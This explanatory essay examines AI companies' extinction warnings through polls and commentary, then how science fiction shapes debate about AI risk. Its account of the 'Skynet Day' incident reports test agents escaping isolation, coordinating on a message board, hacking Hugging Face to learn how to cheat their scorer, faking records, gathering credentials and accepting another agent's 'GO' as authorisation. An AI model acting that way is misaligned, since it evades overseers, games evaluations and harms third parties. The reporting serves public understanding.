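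In a Blue Rose Research poll from that week, cited by Franzen, 64% of about 2,300 respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The chart is dated 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned and before Amodei's essay, so most respondents had little time to hear about either. That makes the poll weak evidence of a response to the warnings, although Franzen treats it as one and a Bloomberg journalist called it a year's worth of changing attitudes in one week. Blue Rose is also Democratic-aligned, and a technology think tank has criticised its AI polls for leading questions.

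### What would tell the readings apart

Commentators tend to argue about motives that nobody outside a company can see. Each reading does imply some things that outsiders could check, or that might come out in a lawsuit:

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The warnings are sincere | Executives are as worried in private as in public, and some people give up money or power because of the danger. | Internal messages treat the danger as remote, or a company refuses an enforceable limit that would bind its rivals too. |
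| They are marketing | A company plans to attract investors or customers with fear, or warns more loudly before it sells shares. | The warnings lose the company business, and executives keep repeating them. |
| They are a bid for favourable rules | The rules a company proposes cost its rivals more than they cost the company. | The company supports rules that would hurt its own business at least as much. |
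| They distract from present harms | News coverage and legislation on present harms decline as talk of extinction grows. | Both subjects get more attention together. |

### Are the warnings sincere?

Jacob Coxon gave up money to deliver his warning. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' shares vest after six, so he left before he owned any. If he had wanted to boost Anthropic's value, he could have waited two months and profited from it. He also told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, an accusation he would probably have made if he had only wanted attention.

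This is good evidence about Coxon but much weaker evidence about the executives who stayed, whose views he can only report. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. If that is true, it counts heavily against the view that the warnings are marketing, because people using fear to sell a product would express more of it in public than among colleagues. Hubinger's reply supports Coxon's account, although Hubinger was also speaking in public.

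The staff letter is weaker evidence of fear among employees than the number of signatures suggests. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, concludes that many employees are "terrified" of what might happen next. But he also praises the letter's wording because people could sign it without endorsing a particular view of the risks. The signatures therefore can't show how frightened the signatories are. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Signing was also fairly safe for Anthropic's staff because their chief executive had signed too, whereas the Google employees who petitioned against Project Maven in 2018 were opposing their employer.

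People who sincerely believe their own warnings about AI still have to explain why they keep building it. Stanciuc calls this "not hypocrisy but a trap", because nobody involved thinks stopping alone would help. Coxon gives a similar account of Anthropic, though he calls joining the race a "hubristic gamble" that a private company shouldn't take.

The trap is a believable explanation, and it fits the request in a letter for ways to slow everyone down together. But a company could use the same explanation to excuse almost anything. It would be more convincing if the companies accepted an enforceable limit that also bound their competitors, but the White House accord didn't test whether they would.

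Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, accepts that AI is dangerous. In Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, he said it was good that Anthropic at least warned people, but he was not convinced by the argument that it should keep developing AI in case China got there first.

### Are they a sales pitch?

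Richard Seymour argues bluntly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that talk of extinction from people inside AI companies is really a boast about how much their work matters, and a claim that it deserves investment on a scale never seen before. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, is more careful in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He jokes that an AI able to end civilisation can surely answer some emails, but he accepts that the risks may be real.

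Some warnings read like advertisements because they also describe how capable the technology will be, which could encourage investors to buy. In a comment on the staff letter, Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks" and wrote that the leading developers would soon have AI that could beat the most capable humans on nearly every measure of intelligence.

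Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, so evidence that Coxon or Amodei is sincere doesn't refute his claim. But the claim depends on the warnings bringing in money, and there is little evidence that they do.

The warnings did not put investors off. Ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, called the possibility of an apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". Kirsten Korosec suggested in a discussion among TechCrunch editors that the market might value a company more highly because its models seem dangerous, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026).

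Yet investors may have bought the shares for Anthropic's sales and ignored the warnings. The Business Times explains why ignoring them can make financial sense. Shareholders may get rich if the fears are overblown, and if the fears are justified, everything else they own will be worthless too, so they gain nothing by keeping their money somewhere safer. By this reasoning, the share price would rise even if every investor believed the warnings, and even if the warnings added nothing to the price.

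The timing of the warnings doesn't show whether they were marketing, either. September's warnings came shortly before a huge sale of shares, as one would expect of marketing, but also soon after the Hugging Face attack. Serazio himself points out that AI researchers and executives issued much the same warnings in an open letter in March 2023, before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

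Fear looks like a poor way to sell AI to ordinary customers, and companies' own advertising seems to favour convenience instead. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. He describes adverts in which AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter.

Public alarm can also hurt AI companies. According to The New Republic, voters in November's midterm elections rejected AI data centres and elected Democrats who are expected to slow their construction, and the markets fell. Fear of extinction was probably not the main reason, since people also object to the electricity data centres use, but companies that need permission to build have little to gain from frightening nearby residents.

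To Sean O'Kane, another TechCrunch editor, events like the Hugging Face attack suggested that some companies have not fully understood how their models behave, and didn't look like carefully packaged publicity. He also joked that Anthropic's lawyers might have to explain in its prospectus that human extinction would have a material adverse effect on the business. Even a serious warning in a prospectus would prove little, because companies list every risk they can think of there to protect themselves from lawsuits.

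### Are they a bid for favourable rules?

Conservatives also question the companies' motives. Charles Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, accuses Anthropic of amplifying fear to get Washington to write rules that favor the company. Amodei has lobbied and testified for limits on selling advanced chips to China. Wilcox also says that Anthropic has cast suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone can download and which compete with the closed models it sells.

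The chip limits fit his argument fairly well, because they would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals while doing little harm to Anthropic. Amodei's September call for outside observers is harder to explain this way, since they would be watching Anthropic too. A rule can also benefit the company that proposes it and still be a good rule. Smoke alarm makers will support a law requiring alarms in every home, but the alarms still save lives.

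Wilcox also reports that a communications firm, DEY, sought interviews for Coxon after he resigned. Even if that is correct, it doesn't show that Anthropic arranged his warning. Coxon had accused the company of acting irresponsibly and wanted people to hear the accusation, so he had his own reasons to accept the firm's help.

The American polling company Verasight asked the public about such motives. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) covers 1,690 US adults, whom it questioned on 18 and 19 June and weighted to match the adult population. The margin of error is plus or minus 2.8 percentage points for the whole sample, and larger for the age groups. Verasight told respondents that "AI companies have proposed regulations for the AI industry" and asked which statement about the proposals best reflected their view:

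| The proposals are... | All | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primarily designed to benefit the companies, by favouring established firms and blocking competition | 43% | 53% | 43% | 39% | 39% |
| Equally motivated by public interest and self-interest | 15% | 12% | 16% | 15% | 14% |
| Primarily designed to protect the public, by companies that genuinely want to prevent harm | 9% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 8% |
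| Not sure, or not enough information | 33% | 24% | 32% | 37% | 38% |

Nearly five times as many people said the warnings benefit the companies as said they protect the public, a gap far too large for sampling error to explain. Older people were less likely than the youngest adults to say the warnings benefit the companies, mainly because more of them were unsure. They were hardly more likely to say the warnings protect the public.

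However, Verasight asked about proposals for regulation rather than warnings, and didn't specify which proposals. None of the possible answers exactly fitted the view that the companies wanted good publicity. The survey also came before the staff letter, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, so it doesn't measure how people judged any of them.

Verasight also asked about a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model (*What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026). Asked whom they trusted more, if they had to pick, "to determine whether the model is safe", 30% of people chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Republicans chose the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9%, and Democrats also trusted the government more. Since most people had no opinion, the result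 is a poor guide to how much Americans trust AI companies in general.

More people had an opinion when Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies. Forty-nine percent said the government should, even if the companies disagree, and 15% said the companies should, because they understand the technology better than regulators. Another 35% were unsure. Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) chose the government at nearly the same rate.

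People who suspect the companies' motives don't necessarily oppose the kind of rules that companies suggest. Eighty-nine percent of respondents supported making companies publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review before release. Eighty-one percent supported letting the federal government block a risky system. Thirty-seven percent thought AI companies did more harm than good, 27% thought they did more good than harm, and 37% thought they did about equal amounts of each. More people, 51%, thought social media companies did more harm than good.

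Verasight tested whether naming a policy's sponsor, in this case a senator, affects support for it. It described a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, attributing it to Senator Bernie Sanders for half the sample and to an unnamed senator for the rest. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The same experiment with a safety rule, attributed to Anthropic for some respondents, would show whether a company's backing reduces public support for the rule.

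### Do they distract from present harms?

Seymour also complains that the "extinction fantasy" distracts from damage AI is already doing. Anthony Ha of TechCrunch, who takes the recent loss of control over models seriously, has a similar worry about jobs, data centres' energy use and the climate. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) thinks "criti-hype", his term for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power, may lead people to conclude that the companies are masking everyday harms such as copyright theft.

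The writer Cory Doctorow would rather discuss who controls AI at work. In *AI doomerism is misplaced*, a June 2026 interview with Salon, he uses the automation theorists' term "centaur" for a person assisted by a machine. His "reverse centaur" is a worker directed by one, such as a delivery driver who has to keep up with an algorithm.

Surveys suggest that worrying about extinction does not stop people from worrying about job losses. In Verasight's survey, 87% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing job losses, and 85% about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down, so at least 72% were concerned about both. In the Blue Rose poll, 80% expected extensive job losses within five to ten years and 64% thought a threat to humanity was likely, so at least 44% held both views.

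The distraction argument could still be right about legislators and editors, who have less room for competing issues than the public does, because a committee can hold only so many hearings and a front page can carry only so many stories. A researcher could test this by counting bills and articles on biased software, working conditions and energy use before and after September 2026. Earlier news coverage gives the argument little support, since Allaham and colleagues found that far more articles mentioned societal risks than existential ones.

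Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* makes the opposite complaint, that many left-wing writers dismiss AI's capabilities as hype and so leave the argument about its future to the right. One of its examples is Doctorow, who has described AI as a "spicy autocomplete machine". The criticism matters for present harms too, because a union negotiating over automation needs to know what next year's systems will be able to do. If the companies' claims are even partly true, the union will need a much stronger agreement than one that assumes AI can only guess the next word.

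### Philip Ball's critique and its opponents

*We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball's October essay for Prospect, focuses more on why so many people believed the companies than on what the companies want. He argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long history of stories about intelligent machines and on a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Journalists then assumed that the people making the technology must know best. Ball thinks critics should challenge this framing instead of arguing over probabilities.

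He is right that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on human extinction. Hubinger can judge better than most people how well researchers understand current models, but his figure also depends on how governments, armies and companies will behave over ten years. Ha called it a subjective probability with no verifiable calculation behind it.

But Ball goes too far if he means that the industry invented the story. He himself mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, Stephen Hawking's warnings, and Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who run a research institute outside the industry. The MisAnthropic signatories are clearly not trying to promote Anthropic either. Ball could reply that the industry turned a minority opinion into front-page news. The reaction to Coxon supports that reply, because outsiders had been making the same claim for years and it got far more attention when an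 Anthropic employee resigned over it.

Ball's opponents have mostly argued about the danger itself. Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* defends the fear of superintelligence against Pinker, a psychologist who doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep growing. Alexander answers that newer models are plainly more intelligent than older ones and will at some point surpass people. The danger could be real even if the companies' motives are not good and Ball is right about the industry's influence, so a company's interest in a claim is a reason to check the claim, not to dismiss it.

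Ball's complaint about journalists is easier to act on. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked him how anyone arrives at such an estimate and what would make him lower it.

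## How science fiction is used in arguments about AI safety

Few people can judge whether a 10% chance of extinction is a sensible estimate, but many have seen a film in which machines try to kill everyone. They use such films to make sense of AI companies' announcements, and two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same film. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, some commentators cited *The Terminator* to argue that the attack was frightening, and others cited it to argue that it wasn't.

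People usually borrow one part of a story and leave the rest:

| Work | What happens | What people borrow |
|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein*, Mary Shelley's novel (1818) | A scientist makes a living creature and abandons it, and it takes revenge on him. | The inventor who loses control of his invention |
| Isaac Asimov's robot stories (from the 1940s) | Robots have to obey built-in laws, the first of which forbids them to harm people. | The hope that engineers can build safety in, although many of the stories turn on a way the laws go wrong |
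| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | HAL 9000, a spaceship's computer, turns on the astronauts to protect its mission. | The calm machine that refuses an order |
| *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels | Skynet, a military computer network, becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. | The machine that decides people are the enemy |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Machines farm people for energy and keep their minds in a simulated world. | The takeover that nobody noticed |
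| *Her* (2013) | A lonely writer falls in love with an AI companion. | The warm, attentive voice |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | A robot wins a young programmer's trust, escapes, and leaves him locked in to die. | The machine whose intentions nobody can read |

### Four uses of a film

Journalists can use a film title in place of a paragraph of explanation. In July 2026, Engadget's *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* opened with AI models that had escaped from a controlled environment and hacked another company, and the question "Sounds like the plot of a Terminator movie, doesn't it?" The comparison let readers picture the event at once, and the article then explained what the models had been trying to do. This kind of shorthand does little harm as long as people read the explanation that follows.

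Some people use the same film as a warning. On 20 September, in NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, presenter Scott Detrow talked about AI taking over more of the drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and said, "friends, we saw the movie". He thought James Cameron, who wrote and directed *The Terminator*, had already shown what happens when people give AI too much power. But the plot isn't evidence of what a real AI would do, because Skynet, the film's AI, attacks humanity to give the film a story. According to an Associated Press article on WTOP's website, legend has it that the idea came to Cameron in a fever dream when he was ill from something he had eaten.

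Rich Lowry had used the film to dismiss the danger six days earlier, in The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026). He denied that "we are living in the plot of *The Terminator*" and argued that people who have seen how it ends are unlikely to give an AI control of nuclear weapons. Both Detrow and Lowry assume that everyone knows the film, but Detrow is amazed that nobody in power has learned from it, while Lowry is confident that they have.

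Lowry also asks, reasonably, how an AI without a body would kill everyone. But he uses Skynet as his example, which makes the danger easier to dismiss. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted the column, had warned of systems that could "hack anything", and such a system could take control of the missiles without anyone giving it access.

Companies also use fiction to sell products. In May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, Sam Altman posted the single word "her" on X. He was inviting customers to expect the AI companion from the film *Her*.

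### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The article on WTOP's website called 22 July "Skynet Day" and described the name as the new shorthand. The name reached at least Romania, where HotNews.ro's *A venit „Ziua Skynet” și noi n-am băgat de seamă?* asked whether Skynet Day had come without anyone noticing and reported suspicions about OpenAI. However, the Romanian article repeats much of the Associated Press text, so it is weak evidence that many people were using the name.

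The date of "Skynet Day" is misleading because it is the day after OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

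The OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives 22 July as the date of the hack itself. AI wrote the summary, and the OECD doesn't treat these entries as its official view. But anyone who relied on the entry could think OpenAI spotted the attack immediately, when its security alert actually came eight days after the break-in.

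The published reports, which appeared in late August, make a detailed comparison with the films possible:

| | *The Terminator* films | The published reports |
|---|---|---|
| How the machines got their chance | The US military takes people out of decisions about strategic defence. | OpenAI tested agents with reduced safeguards. |
| What they were trying to do | Skynet fights for its own survival. | The agents tried to cheat on a test. |
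| How they worked together | A single network runs the war. | About 1,200 separate agents shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. |
| What happened when people intervened | Skynet starts a nuclear war when they try to switch it off. | OpenAI rebuilt the software that held an earlier message board, and the agents made a new board the same day. |
| The harm | Three billion people die. | Agents obtained login credentials and limited private data. |

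In both cases, machines did something serious that nobody had ordered and got past the people who were supposed to be in control. OpenAI reports that some of the agents called themselves a "swarm" or "collective", words that faintly recall science fiction films.

The agents' motive was much less dramatic than a science fiction plot. METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep them under control, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat within hours but considered it a risk that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper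 with it.

Their worry was unfounded. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent got its answer, so the agents' hack of another company did not improve their scores.

In the Terminator films, Skynet goes to war because people try to switch it off. By contrast, some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs early because this would give the other agents information about the scorer. Others declined to take part in the attack, including one that wrote in its reasoning that the hacking was "clearly unethical" and left the message board.

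The attack was still dangerous. Agents found a way to fake parts of their own records. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and the examples that METR and Redwood found were easy to spot, but a better version of the same trick could fool a human investigator.

In July, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the system wasn't trying to take control of the world "a la Terminator" and was "just trying to cheat on a test". This was a fairly accurate description of the motive, though Marcus still thought people should treat the hack as a wake-up call. He also wrote that the system had not developed goals of its own. OpenAI's later findings complicate that claim, because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group.

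The computer scientist Cal Newport was more reassuring, writing that "Skynet isn't about to gain sentience" and that nothing fundamentally surprising had happened. A month later, OpenAI reported that agents it had meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages, dividing up work and taking over one another's goals. Newport was probably right about sentience, but AI systems can behave in ways their makers didn't expect without being sentient.

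### What OpenAI had left undone

Someone who thinks of Skynet will naturally ask what the machine wanted. To judge OpenAI, people also need to know what the company had done to prevent the attack. OpenAI's own account includes damaging admissions.

OpenAI had not applied the protections it uses for customers. When it later tested models with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, their tendency to break into computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a system that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests.

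In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board and had also found cases of forbidden internet access. Leaders handling a security incident in early July did not know about the board or understand its importance, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure to act on several warnings.

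Outsiders have confirmed little of this, because OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from their investigation. The admissions are fairly believable because they embarrass the company. Its claim that its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach deserves more caution, because the claim refers to its August system, which OpenAI had by then improved using hindsight.

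The Skynet article mentioned none of these failures. Most became public a month later, but reporters already knew in July that OpenAI had tested the models with reduced safeguards, and Engadget included this in its much shorter story. The Associated Press instead wrote that governments were slow and that humanity couldn't agree on guardrails.

Newport dismissed talk of Skynet but criticized OpenAI harshly. He blamed the company's "sloppiness" and cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had used increasingly aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic, and had been warned that they could lead to a hacking incident. So a person can reject the film comparison and still hold the company responsible, perhaps more easily than someone preoccupied with fear of the AI.

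Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* asked whether OpenAI was about to break a promise. OpenAI had said in its safety framework that if a model reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and Platformer thought the attack seemed to qualify. OpenAI did not answer the question. In August it said it had paused some of its training and used the pause to strengthen security, but it did not say whether the model behind the attack had reached the critical level.

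Platformer's writer, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that a company is responsible for its models even if it can't fully control them. *The Terminator* is a poor guide to that kind of responsibility because its war has already happened by the opening scene, when it is too late for safety inspections. In July 2026, OpenAI could still be questioned, and some people did so without mentioning the film. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wanted regular independent safety testing and disclosure to be mandatory. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted questions about liability, although Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had acted without malice.

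### Vance and Frankenstein

US Vice President JD Vance used Frankenstein to talk about AI companies' responsibility. In mid-September 2026, just after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for governments and companies to pace AI development, Vance replied on the All-In Podcast, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation* reports that he told developers to give other companies the tools they need to defend themselves, and not to ask the government for regulation.

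Vance had a point, since people are entitled to ask why a company that fears its own product doesn't stop. He also avoided the usual accusation of bad faith, saying that everyone he knew considered Amodei sincere. He was milder than President Trump, who had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax that week, according to Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, which relays a Guardian report.

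Galbraith (2026) was less impressed in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, and saw Vance's position as a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans could copy when they want to move beyond Trump. Whatever Vance's motives, his advice doesn't address the companies' usual excuse that less careful rivals would carry on without them.

His complaint about defensive tools also applies to his own government. Hugging Face couldn't use the leading American models to fight off OpenAI's agents and had to use Chinese ones. Platformer explains that the Trump administration had required companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before releasing them.

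Like most people, Vance used the name Frankenstein for the creature. In Shelley's novel, Victor Frankenstein is the scientist, and he takes something like Vance's advice. He starts to make a second creature, thinks about the danger and destroys it. The first creature then kills his best friend and his bride. Victor finally goes to a magistrate, who is sympathetic but doubts that anyone can catch the creature.

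The plot of *Frankenstein* supports early intervention by the authorities at least as much as it supports the opposite view, though a novel can't settle whether the United States should regulate AI. *Frankenstein* also suits an argument about broken promises better than *The Terminator* does, because readers spend most of the novel with the man who made the creature and can easily blame him.

### The Terminator conundrum

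American military officials used film references long before the Hugging Face attack. On 21 January 2016, General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US military, spoke at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank (transcript in Brookings, 2016). He used the term "Terminator conundrum" for the possibility that machines could soon make life-and-death decisions before people have agreed on rules for them. "Where do we want to cross that line, and who crosses that first?" he asked, according to Breaking Defense's *The Terminator Conundrum* (2016).

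Selva wanted an international debate, and the film helped him draw attention to a subject that usually interests lawyers and weapons specialists. Breaking Defense illustrated its story with a picture of the robot army from *Terminator 3*.

He partly answered that August, when he told an audience at another Washington think tank that humans would always be involved in war. *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016) presented this as a promise in its headline. Garamone (2016), writing for the Defense Department's own news service, began his report of the same event with the plot of *The Terminator* and suggested that it might not be so far-fetched.

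Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that the Pentagon's directive on such weapons doesn't ban them. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and officials can argue about what is appropriate. People also disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. In Ukraine, a human operator selects a target for a drone called the Bumblebee, which can then carry out the rest of the attack by itself. Someone who pictures a Terminator would probably say that the Bumblebee isn't an autonomous weapon because a person chose the target, but others might say that a person ought to be in charge at the moment of the strike.

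Companies' promises about weapons also rely on disputed terms. In its February 2026 deal with the Pentagon, OpenAI promised that the military would not use its technology to "direct autonomous weapons systems". Transformer found this promise weaker than it first appeared. The definition of an autonomous weapons system is still disputed, so it is hard to know what the promise rules out.

Reynolds (2023), writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objects more broadly that talk of Terminators draws attention away from duller software that already affects who lives and dies, such as programs that sort intelligence and suggest targets. Israel has used two such programs. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that one of them, Lavender, scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says that its analysts check targets independently.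 A Reddit user joked that Skynet had arrived under the pleasant name of Lavender. The joke brought the program into the conversation, but The Terminator doesn't cover the important questions of how the scores are worked out and how carefully the analysts check them.

Reynolds also worries that the comparison encourages an arms race. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that decide faster than people, even if they decide badly. The comparison makes building similar weapons seem almost unavoidable, because no country wants to be without weapons its rivals have. Selva, in the same department, used the film to talk about limits instead.

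The argument for keeping up seems to be winning. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

### OpenAI and *Her*

The actress Scarlett Johansson voiced Samantha, the AI companion in *Her*. TechTarget's *AI companies losing public trust in safety* recounts that after OpenAI's demonstration in May 2024, she accused the company of copying that voice. She said that Altman had asked her to provide a voice for ChatGPT and that she had declined. OpenAI denied the accusation but withdrew the voice, which it called Sky. Days later, the Washington Post cited records showing that OpenAI had not copied her voice.

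The records are good evidence against the accusation of copying. They don't show whether OpenAI wanted people to think of the film, because a company can hire a different actress in good faith and still try to profit from a resemblance. Altman's one-word post makes it hard to argue that he didn't want people to make the connection.

In the same week as the row, Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on keeping very powerful AI under control, left the company and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded his team. The two stories were largely unrelated, but both supported the suspicion that OpenAI cared more about charming the public than about keeping its safety promises.

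Altman's post left out how *Her* ends. Samantha turns out to be talking to thousands of other people and to be in love with hundreds of them, and then she and the other AI companions leave. That day OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, whose users protested when the company later retired it. Although Samantha chooses to leave, the film's ending was still some warning about becoming attached to software that somebody else controls.

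Other founders have been just as selective. Elon Musk's xAI said in 2023 that it had modelled its chatbot, Grok, on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic novel about an electronic guidebook with an answer to almost everything. The novel also mocks a robot manufacturer's marketing department. Near the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay on the good AI could do, Amodei used a novel by Iain M. Banks to describe the kind of society he would like to see.

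A company risks almost nothing by making these references. Altman's post wasn't a commitment, so nobody could later accuse him of breaking a promise, but it could still raise customers' hopes.

### Do film references make real risks look silly?

Amodei thinks science fiction can damage a serious argument. In the same essay, he wrote that people who discuss radical AI futures often use a tone that makes their claims sound unreal, and that this leads others to take them less seriously.

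The reaction to the Hugging Face attack gives him some support. Lowry could present fear of AI as fear of Skynet, and most readers already know that Skynet isn't real. Another sceptic told Platformer's writer that OpenAI's model wasn't sentient and had simply learned from "Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Platformer replied persuasively that if models pick up bad behaviour from stories about machines that behave badly, people have more reason to worry, because the internet is full of such stories.

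But some of the people who mention *The Terminator* to dismiss a risk would probably dismiss it anyway, with a different joke. Many others would struggle to picture the problem at all without films. The reference in Selva's talk is the best example of one that made a difficult subject easier to discuss. It worked because he used it to ask a question that people who had never read about the laws of war could understand. "Skynet Day" comes with no question, so people can repeat it without learning why the agents escaped or what OpenAI should have done.

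Even Reynolds accepts that fiction can help analysts imagine situations they would otherwise miss. It helps more when the story fits. On NPR, Detrow kept returning to *The Terminator*, while his colleague Geoff Brumfiel preferred *Ex Machina*, because viewers realise only in its last moments that they never knew what the robot was thinking. Brumfiel had been reading strange messages that the agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote without being told to. His comparison raises the practical question of how a company can check what a model is trying to do before relying on it.

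Asimov's stories fit one episode from the attack better than any of the films do. An agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's system but hesitated because it recognised that its instructions didn't cover harming a real company. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent had a rule against unauthorised harm, but it treated the message as authorisation and went ahead without checking who was entitled to give permission.

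## What stories do to expectations of AI

When someone compares a new AI system to Skynet, the Terminator films may have shaped her beliefs about AI, or they may only have given her a quick way to describe a worry she already had. The research mostly fits the second explanation better, although few studies could detect a slow change over a lifetime of watching films. People who blame science fiction for public fear of AI usually assume the first.

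Stories about machines taking over could make that future easier to imagine, make it seem more likely, or make people want stricter rules for AI companies. They could also do one of these without the others. For example, a swimmer who has seen *Jaws* can picture a shark attack in detail but may still think one very unlikely at her local beach, and she may or may not want the council to put up nets.

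### What people can imagine

In *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter describe interviews with 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. They held 30 interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They left out STEM students and anyone who worked in IT because they wanted people without expert knowledge. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

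Each interview lasted 30 minutes to an hour. The students described a very bad future involving AI and robots, and a very good one, without having to say whether either was likely. In a separate part of the interview, they said what they expected to happen. This separation is the main strength of the design, because a survey of likelihood alone can't distinguish a future that people find hard to believe from one they have never pictured.

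Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction unprompted. About a third used a well-known title in place of a description, and one student described a terrible future only as "Like the Matrix!" Others described wars against robots, dictatorships run by machines, and people sitting at home with nothing useful to do, as in the animated film *WALL-E*. Films also influenced students who hadn't seen them. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from other people and internet jokes.

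Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that even people who feel unaffected may draw on it. That may be true, but a person can mention a famous story without having taken her opinions from it, just as she can call her boss a Scrooge without having learned what to think of employers from Dickens.

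The students found good futures much harder to describe than bad ones, in which civilisation had collapsed. They hoped that AI would cure diseases or take over dangerous jobs, but most said little about what such a society would be like. The most common theme was ease, with robots that cook, clean and wash the dishes in a world otherwise much like the present, which is close to what companies promise in their adverts. The students mentioned only a few positive examples from science fiction, including *Star Wars* and *Her*, and some borrowed the cheerful opening of a film, before the plot goes wrong.

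Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the imagination gap. They think science fiction gives people many familiar plots about disaster into which they can fit new events, and very few about success. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some who chose the good future seemed to be expressing a hope. One said it was easier to imagine partly because he wanted it to happen.

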